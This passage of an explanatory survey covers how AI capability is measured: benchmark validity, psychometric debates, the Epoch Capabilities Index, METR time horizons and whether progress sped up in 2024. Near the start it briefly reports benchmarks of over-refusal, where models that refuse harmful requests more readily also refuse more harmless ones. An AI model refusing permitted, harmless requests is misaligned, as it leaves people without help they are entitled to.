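Separating reasoning from knowledge helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks, which shows that the benchmarks are poor evidence for two separate abilities. The result doesn't prove that the two abilities are the same in language models, because the open models in the sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general effect.

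Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label were often only weakly correlated, and for some pairs the correlation was close to zero or negative. The benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) worked as their designers intended. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, as one would expect if models differ in how readily they refuse.

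The most practical finding is that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may have reasoned badly. AI companies often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a model that merely reasons better could appear to have become less biased.

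Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. The strongest divide was between tests graded by another language model and all other tests. Many of the model-graded tests seem to be refusal tests, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate. But one multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests, which points to format.

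A high correlation with similar tests is only indirect evidence that a score will be useful. Kearns tested prediction directly, using 4,395 models and 19 sets of tasks. He hid one set at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden set to estimate how those abilities affected scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

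Abilities estimated from other tests gave much better predictions than the models' size. The average squared error was 3.56 when the prediction used only size, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with Kearns's version of factor analysis. The advantage of factor analysis over principal components was not statistically significant, and 70% of it came from a single set of tasks, so the more elaborate psychometric method has not yet been shown to predict better than the simpler one.

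### Models as test-takers

The usual statistics of psychometrics assume separate individuals, but as Hardy and colleagues point out, many leaderboard entries are variants of a few base models. If 50 models form ten families of five, and results within each family correlate at 0.8, an average estimated from them is only about as precise as one from 12 unrelated models. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would leave the failures out of the data.

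It isn't even clear what counts as an individual. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model is still the same "person" after further training, or when a prompt tells it to play a different character. They suggest treating a model's answers as one person's if the answers vary little and as a population's if they vary a lot, but don't know how much variation should separate the two cases.

Better statistics solve part of the problem. Desai and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families, so that near-copies did not count as independent evidence. They also got similar results for models from before and after October 2024. Neither step can correct for models that companies never released. Scales that don't depend on the other models tested, such as ADeLe's, avoid the problem.

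Psychologists keep professional IQ tests secret so that people can't practise on them, as Hernández-Orallo noted in 2014. By contrast, 38% of the AI benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Item response theory makes it easier to introduce new questions, but putting them on the old scale requires data from models that haven't memorised the old questions. If a model has memorised them, its lower score on the new questions will make those look harder than they are.

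A model's answers also depend on how a question is worded, and Wang and colleagues distinguish two effects. If paraphrasing a question moves the score up or down at random, the test is less reliable, and averaging over several wordings helps. If a certain kind of prompt always raises the score, the test may also be measuring something else, and averaging won't remove that effect.

Differences in procedure can even change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier collection of tests that gave models some solved examples first. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.74 on ten benchmarks but at only 0.25 on the four that were sensitive to format. These figures are rough, because the two studies had only three models in common.

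A deeper disagreement is whether AI has a stable ability to measure. *Position* (2023), which argues that AI evaluation should learn from how we test humans, treats a trait as constant even when the answers vary. The psychometrician John Rust doubts that this works for AI in conversation. In *When Intelligence Left the Test* (2026), he argues that classical tests were built for abilities that exist before the test begins, whereas AI adapts during a dialogue. Evaluators could make the conversation part of the test conditions, but the score would then apply only to conversations of that kind.

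### Are abilities quantities?

The psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic objection, which applies to people as well as machines. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he argues that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities, like length, when they might only have an order, like military rank. In his view, psychometricians have never seriously tested this assumption and ignore the fact that they haven't.

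Michell blames this partly on a popular definition by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, which counts any assignment of numbers according to a rule as measurement. By that definition, every benchmark measures something. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) distinguishes showing that an attribute is a quantity from building an instrument to measure it. AI researchers have worked almost entirely on building instruments.

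Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that item response theory does test the assumption that ability is quantitative. Researchers fit a model that combines this assumption with others, and reject the model if it doesn't match the answers. A mismatch could also mean that the test requires several abilities, or that the model is wrong about how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability, but scientists can never test one hypothesis on its own.

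Borsboom and Mellenbergh also point out that the simplest item response model, in which all questions have the same slope, has the structure that Michell asks for. In this model, success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Take three AI systems with abilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and three questions with difficulties b₁, b₂ and b₃. Suppose the first system does at least as well on question 2 as the second does on question 1, and the second does at least as well on question 3 as the third does on question 2:

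θ₁ − b₂ ≥ θ₂ − b₁

θ₂ − b₃ ≥ θ₃ − b₂

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives

θ₁ − b₃ ≥ θ₃ − b₁

The first system must therefore do at least as well on question 3 as the third system does on question 1. This condition, called double cancellation, depends only on the order of the success rates, so researchers can check it without assuming any particular curve. If it clearly fails, ability and difficulty don't combine in this simple way.

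The check is difficult with people because they remember a question and so can't answer it afresh a hundred times. A language model can, so AI researchers could test Michell's hypothesis more directly than psychologists can. CAISI's version of item response theory, which uses equal slopes, would be a natural place to start. The Epoch Capabilities Index lets slopes differ, so this defence doesn't directly apply to it.

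In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) is not persuaded by models that fit well, because test designers usually throw out the questions that don't fit and, with enough effort, could find questions to fit almost any model. In an earlier rejoinder, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell insists that the charge of pathological science is against psychometricians, not their models.

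AI data give this scepticism some support. When Ho and colleagues built Epoch's index, a straight line with a floor and a ceiling predicted missing scores as well as the S-shaped curve did. The two curves can put different distances between the same AI systems, so good predictions alone don't show which distances are right. Robert Mokken developed a kind of item response model that assumes only that the chance of success rises with ability and that the curves of different questions don't cross. It can rank AI systems but can't measure the gaps between them, so it couldn't show that progress has accelerated.

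### Psychology or safety engineering?

Engineering is another possible model for the discipline. An engineer who approves a lift specifies the load, the working conditions and the ways it could fail, then checks that it stays safe with some margin. She doesn't measure the lift's general ability. An AI evaluator following this model would choose a particular use, decide which failures are unacceptable and test for those.

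The two approaches need different kinds of evidence. A psychologist who measures an ability expects the answers to different questions to correlate, because the same ability should affect them all. The items on a safety checklist don't have to correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs. These signs need not correlate, and it would be a mistake to drop one because it didn't match the others. The weak correlations among safety benchmarks may have the same explanation, since what counts as safe depends on the task, the user and the setting.

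Rare failures are another reason to prefer the engineering approach. An ability score, such as one for medical reasoning, shows roughly which tasks a system can do. It can't establish whether the system recommends a fatal dose more than once in 1,000 cases, which a hospital may need to know. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 independent, representative cases without such an error.

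The results of engineering tests apply only to the conditions tested, so a new version of the model, a different hospital or a malicious user may require new trials. General-purpose systems have too many uses to test each one this way. Psychometrics is therefore better suited to measuring overall progress, and engineering tests to deciding whether a system is safe enough for a particular job. An ability profile could still help engineers by showing which parts of the job are likely to exceed the system's abilities.

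### Training, publications and official bodies

Either approach needs people who know both AI and measurement. Hernández-Orallo now runs the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which teaches how to evaluate capabilities and safety. He also helped found the AI Evaluation Digest, a newsletter. Research on AI evaluation appears in general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and at NeurIPS, a large AI conference with a separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

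Shared standards are at an early stage. Hernández-Orallo's recent work includes PREP-Eval, a protocol for preregistration. Evaluators record their plans before they see the results, which makes it harder to pick a favourable test afterwards. The EvalEval Coalition is collecting evaluation results in a common format. This would allow studies like that of Desai and colleagues, which took about 1,050 hours on advanced graphics processors, to be done with much less computing.

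Governments have begun to rely on such work. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Officials are to assess these with suitable methods, including benchmarks, so an invalid benchmark could lead to the wrong legal classification. The EU's AI Office appointed Hernández-Orallo to its scientific panel. The United States has CAISI, and Britain has its AI Security Institute, one of the institutions behind the review by Bean and colleagues.

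Independence from developers is harder to achieve. Kearns cites evidence that companies distorted a popular leaderboard by publishing only selected results. Wang and colleagues want psychometric tests to guide AI training as well as evaluation, much as exams shape what schools teach. Outside evaluators would then need separate questions that developers never see.

Many of the researchers have ties to the industry. Two of the researchers who wrote the psychometrics proposal worked for Microsoft. Meera Desai did part of the benchmark study as an intern there, and one of her co-authors has received support from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Desai and her co-authors still criticised a bias test that AI companies commonly report, and they published the models' answers and scores so that others can check the analysis.

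## What the measures agree on and where they differ

The main attempts to measure overall progress start from different data and put their results on different kinds of scale.

| Measure | What goes in | What the scale depends on | Result | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nine benchmarks with chosen weights | The tests and weights, and in part the other models | One number | Unknown |
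| Legg-Hutter measure | Every computable task | The reference machine | One number | Nothing in practice, since nobody can compute it |
| General factor | Correlations between test scores | The models and tests in the data | One number, sometimes a few | Scores on similar tests |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Average scores on 59 benchmarks | The models and tests in the data | One number, plus three for single fields | Missing benchmark scores, typically to within 10 percentage points |
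| METR's time horizon | Success on timed software tasks | Human working times | One duration for each success rate | Success on similar tasks of a given length |
| AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests in ten domains | Well-educated adults | Profile and total | Unknown |
| DeepMind's framework | Tests of ten faculties | A sample of adults | Profile | Unknown |
| OECD levels | Tests and expert judgement | Human abilities | Profile of nine levels | Unknown |
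| ADeLe | Answers to 16,108 rated questions | Fixed rubrics, written with people in mind | Profile of 18 scores | Success on single new questions |

The measures agree most on which of two models is better. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 by 150 to 126 on the ECI, by 214 minutes to 3.6 minutes on METR's time horizon, and by 57% to 27% on the AGI score. But the gap is 24 points on the ECI, a factor of about 60 on the time horizon, and a factor of about two on the AGI score. Whether AI progress looks steady, exponential or accelerating can therefore depend on the measure.

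### The same trend on two scales

Ho and colleagues worked out how to convert the ECI's raw scores into time horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Here C is a model's capability on the raw scale. The formula explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. For five well-known models, its estimates are within a factor of about 1.5 of METR's original ones.

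| Model | Raw capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

Because C is in the exponent, each increase of 0.19 in C doubles the time horizon, whether the model starts at four minutes or four hours. That increase is about 4.5 points on the published ECI scale, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five points.

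Steady progress on Epoch's scale therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. At 0.55 Epoch units a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so it doubles about every 4.1 months.

The formula has held up surprisingly well. For GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 (about 3.3 raw units), it gives a time horizon of 36 hours, and recent reports put the model's horizon at about a working week. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the formula was fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most, and Epoch AI has changed the index since then.

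Single benchmarks mostly track the time horizon less closely than combined benchmarks do. Across the 18 that Ho and colleagues could check, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would have, even though both it and METR's tests consist mostly of software work. Combining many benchmarks evidently removes a lot of noise.

### The acceleration of 2024

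It is harder to tell whether progress on Epoch's scale has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the record-setting models, let the data determine where the lines met, and found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This corresponds to a fall in the time horizon's doubling time from 6.4 months to 3.3 under the conversion formula. METR's researchers had already suggested a similar change in their data, from about seven months to four.

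Ho and colleagues tested this method on simulated data. It usually detected a simulated doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the data contained no acceleration, it still detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. The method counts an acceleration only if the pace at least doubles, so the factor of 1.95 in the real data fell just short. This result alone is weak evidence that progress sped up.

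Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later analysed 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled versions of the data, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line. The data therefore support a speed-up, but its size and starting date are uncertain. The analysis also found that METR's trend became only 40% faster, and not until October 2024.

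Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It tested them on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted the curves to the early data, predicted the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process.

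On the first three measures, two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

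### Has progress sped up again?

The record ECI score has risen along a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models came out. According to Epoch AI, it went from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. That is 14.8 points a year in the first period and 14.9 in the second. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the trend, but one model's score on a revised version of the index is not enough to establish a new trend.

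METR's data show no slowdown either. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, and cited the ECI as support. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. By November, the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year. A commenter on the post noticed that the 80% time horizon had returned to its earlier, slower trend after o3, but the 80% figures are less reliable.

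Anthropic's internal version of the index shows a more recent acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses it to argue that Claude Mythos Preview brought at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's contains more programming and other long computer tasks, while progress in mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's scale. If so, both indexes could be accurate for the tasks they cover. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, because he thinks programming matters more for whether AI can speed up its own development.

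Progress on WeirdML looks steady when measured in scores but exponential when the scores are converted into hours of human work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* makes this conversion using language models' guesses of how long a human researcher would need to reach various scores on each task. On that scale, the time horizon grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. Because the human times are guesses, the 38 hours mean little.

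### Lewis's objection to both scales

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither scale can show how fast AI is improving. Claims that progress is steady or accelerating require an interval scale, and in his view none exists for AI capability.

The argument separates two steps, from a test score to the trait the test measures, and from that trait to what we care about. Both steps can be approximate if we only want to know who is better. For example, someone who scores higher on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. But both steps have to be nearly exact if we want to know how much better. They are in sprinting, where a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Great footballers run faster than average ones, but footballing ability is not proportional to running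 speed, so we can't use speed to measure how much better one player is than another.

A version of Michell's challenge to psychometrics applies to Epoch's index, because the distances between models depend on the assumed S-shaped curve. If the curve's slope is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three.

Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve a minor problem by itself. He points out that replacing every ECI score with the model's rank would hardly change the chart, since scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97. But this also shows that a chart can look plausible even when the measure behind it is bad. Ranks are a terrible measure of progress, because a company could release one large improvement as 100 small ones and appear to have advanced 100 steps.

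A more serious problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Suppose a group of models improves from 27% to 88% on a new benchmark. If the benchmark's slope is 1, they gained three units on the index. If its slope is 1.5, they gained only two. Distinguishing these cases requires assuming that every benchmark has the same kind of curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

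### Why a longer horizon may exaggerate progress

METR's scale seems safer because hours are a real unit with a true zero, but Lewis argues that they are a real unit of human time and not necessarily of AI capability. The time people need tends to grow exponentially as tasks get steadily harder for them. A person might recall a product from the multiplication table in a second but need weeks of study to answer a question from a doctoral exam. Research on how long people take over test questions supports this pattern.

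Suppose that each step up in difficulty multiplies the time humans need by ten. If an AI system climbs one step a year, its time horizon grows tenfold a year, even though its ability rises by the same amount each year. The exponential growth would come from how human time increases with difficulty. Lewis also found that the logarithm of the time horizon is almost proportional to the simple percentage of METR's tasks that a model solves, with the horizon doubling for each additional 6 percentage points.

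Treating time horizons as amounts of capability leads to strange results. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Any exponential trend produces such comparisons, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

This is a good reason not to call Opus 4.6 more than twice as capable as its predecessor, but the time horizon can still be useful. A company that pays by the hour may care about hours directly, so the unlogged scale could be the right one for it, though it would still need evidence that its work resembles METR's tasks.

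### Could sharper tests have caused the bend?

Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration of 2024 may come from the tests. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones in Epoch AI's data. Without the penalty that Epoch uses to prevent extreme values, the ratio is about two. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Testers began giving models reasoning tests when developers released reasoning models.

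Something similar may have happened with METR's task set, which combines very short software tasks with longer ones. The short tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of the set, and scores start to grow faster at about the point where models have mastered them. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because a model has to get many steps right in a row. If its success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%.

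If this explanation is right, METR's data do not independently confirm Epoch's. Both charts would bend in 2024 because both switch from tests that separate weaker and stronger models less clearly to tests that separate them more clearly. This explanation would also account for the lack of a bend in WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope.

Another feature of METR's scale could have made steady progress look fast in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that 25-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 3-minute ones, and the best models crossed most of that range during the year. In METR's original data, listed by Epoch AI, GPT-4 Turbo had a time horizon of 7 minutes in April 2024 and o1 had one of 39 minutes that December. But this cannot explain why time horizons kept growing just as fast in 2025 and 2026, when models were well beyond that range.

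Steeper slopes alone do not distort the ECI either, because the calculation takes them into account. The index would have to underestimate the slopes of the newer benchmarks by about half, relative to the older ones, to produce the whole bend. Lewis acknowledges that his evidence would also fit if the index handles the slopes correctly and progress sped up. The older benchmarks may also seem to have shallower slopes only because most of the tested models are far too good for them. He did not refit the index to older and newer benchmarks separately, because he expected the data to be too sparse to reveal a real change of pace.

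The other half of his explanation, the shift towards reasoning tests, is more plausible but changes the conclusion less. If the new tests favour reasoning, AI's reasoning still improved faster than before, but its general capability may not have accelerated. Epoch AI has the same doubt.

### Epoch AI's defence and the discussion

Epoch AI treats the ECI scale as linear, so equal gains should be equally "impressive" and a steeper trend means faster progress. It accepts that other things people care about, such as METR's time horizon, need not be proportional to the ECI. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff said the index is better for tracking general progress, while METR's measure is narrower but easier to interpret. They also said that no ECI score corresponds to human-level AI.

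People's impressions do not clearly support Epoch's claim about impressiveness. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although the later step is nearly twice as large on the raw scale. Each model also scores higher than the last on METR's scale, but there the later step is about 30 times as large as the earlier one, by Lewis's calculation.

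Some readers of Lewis's post thought he was objecting to something nobody believed. One wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Another argued that the two scales express the same thing in different units, so they don't conflict. The scales can be converted into each other, but that doesn't establish which one, if either, is proportional to what people want to know.

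A third reader defended imperfect measures by pointing out that even thermometers can disagree between the points at which they were set to match, if they rely on different physical effects. Engineers therefore choose quantities they can measure, use them to predict the outcomes they need, and keep checking whether the predictions hold. By this standard, the ECI is useful if its trend correctly predicts when models will reach a given benchmark score, whether or not each point represents the same amount of capability.

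### Milestones and effects in the real world

Lewis compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of a body and squeezes others. He credits the comparison to Lizka Vaintrob, who had made a similar argument about benchmarks that mix many kinds of task. If a model suddenly solves 60 more problems out of 300, its score rises by the same amount whether it has become much better at mathematics or has learned one trick that all 60 require. Averaging more benchmarks helps only if their distortions differ, so 20 similar benchmarks may provide no more evidence than three independent ones.

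Vaintrob recommends following specific milestones instead, such as the first time a model can do a certain job. Comparing a new model's work with an older model's can show how much better the new one is. Vaintrob would also track how much people use AI, what they will pay for it and how it affects the economy. Unlike Lewis, Vaintrob is fairly comfortable with time horizons, because they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test.

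Lewis also considers economic measures the least bad option. A doubling of unemployment is much easier for most people to understand than an ECI of 300. But economic effects can be a poor guide to capability. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers went from showing a 20% slowdown with AI to a possible 20% speed-up. Extrapolating financial trends can also give absurd results. One commenter calculated that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

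### What rankings alone can show

Many useful claims about progress require only a ranking of models, not the distances between them. If the gap between two models is larger than the measurement error, a ranking shows which one is better on the tests used. Rankings also show when a model passes a fixed milestone, such as solving a problem no earlier model could solve or outscoring a group of human experts.

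Adding release dates makes rankings more informative, because months are a proper unit. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored about the same on the ECI as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March. It was therefore about four months behind, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that. Tracking such lags over the years shows whether a developer is catching up. Prices also allow such comparisons. If a new model matches an old one at a tenth of the cost, that level of performance has become ten times cheaper, however one measures capability.

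The change in 2024 is also visible in the rankings. The reasoning model o1 came out in December 2024 with an ECI of 142.7. GPT-4.5, the best model without such reasoning, came out two months later and scored 137.6, and the two models' 90% intervals do not overlap. Reasoning models were thus ahead of what the older approach could achieve, at least on these benchmarks.

Rankings cannot show that overall progress nearly doubled its pace. Stretching some parts of the score axis and squeezing others can turn any series of rising scores into a straight line without changing the order of the models. Anyone who claims that AI improved faster after 2024, or that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, has to choose a scale and give a reason for treating its steps as equal.
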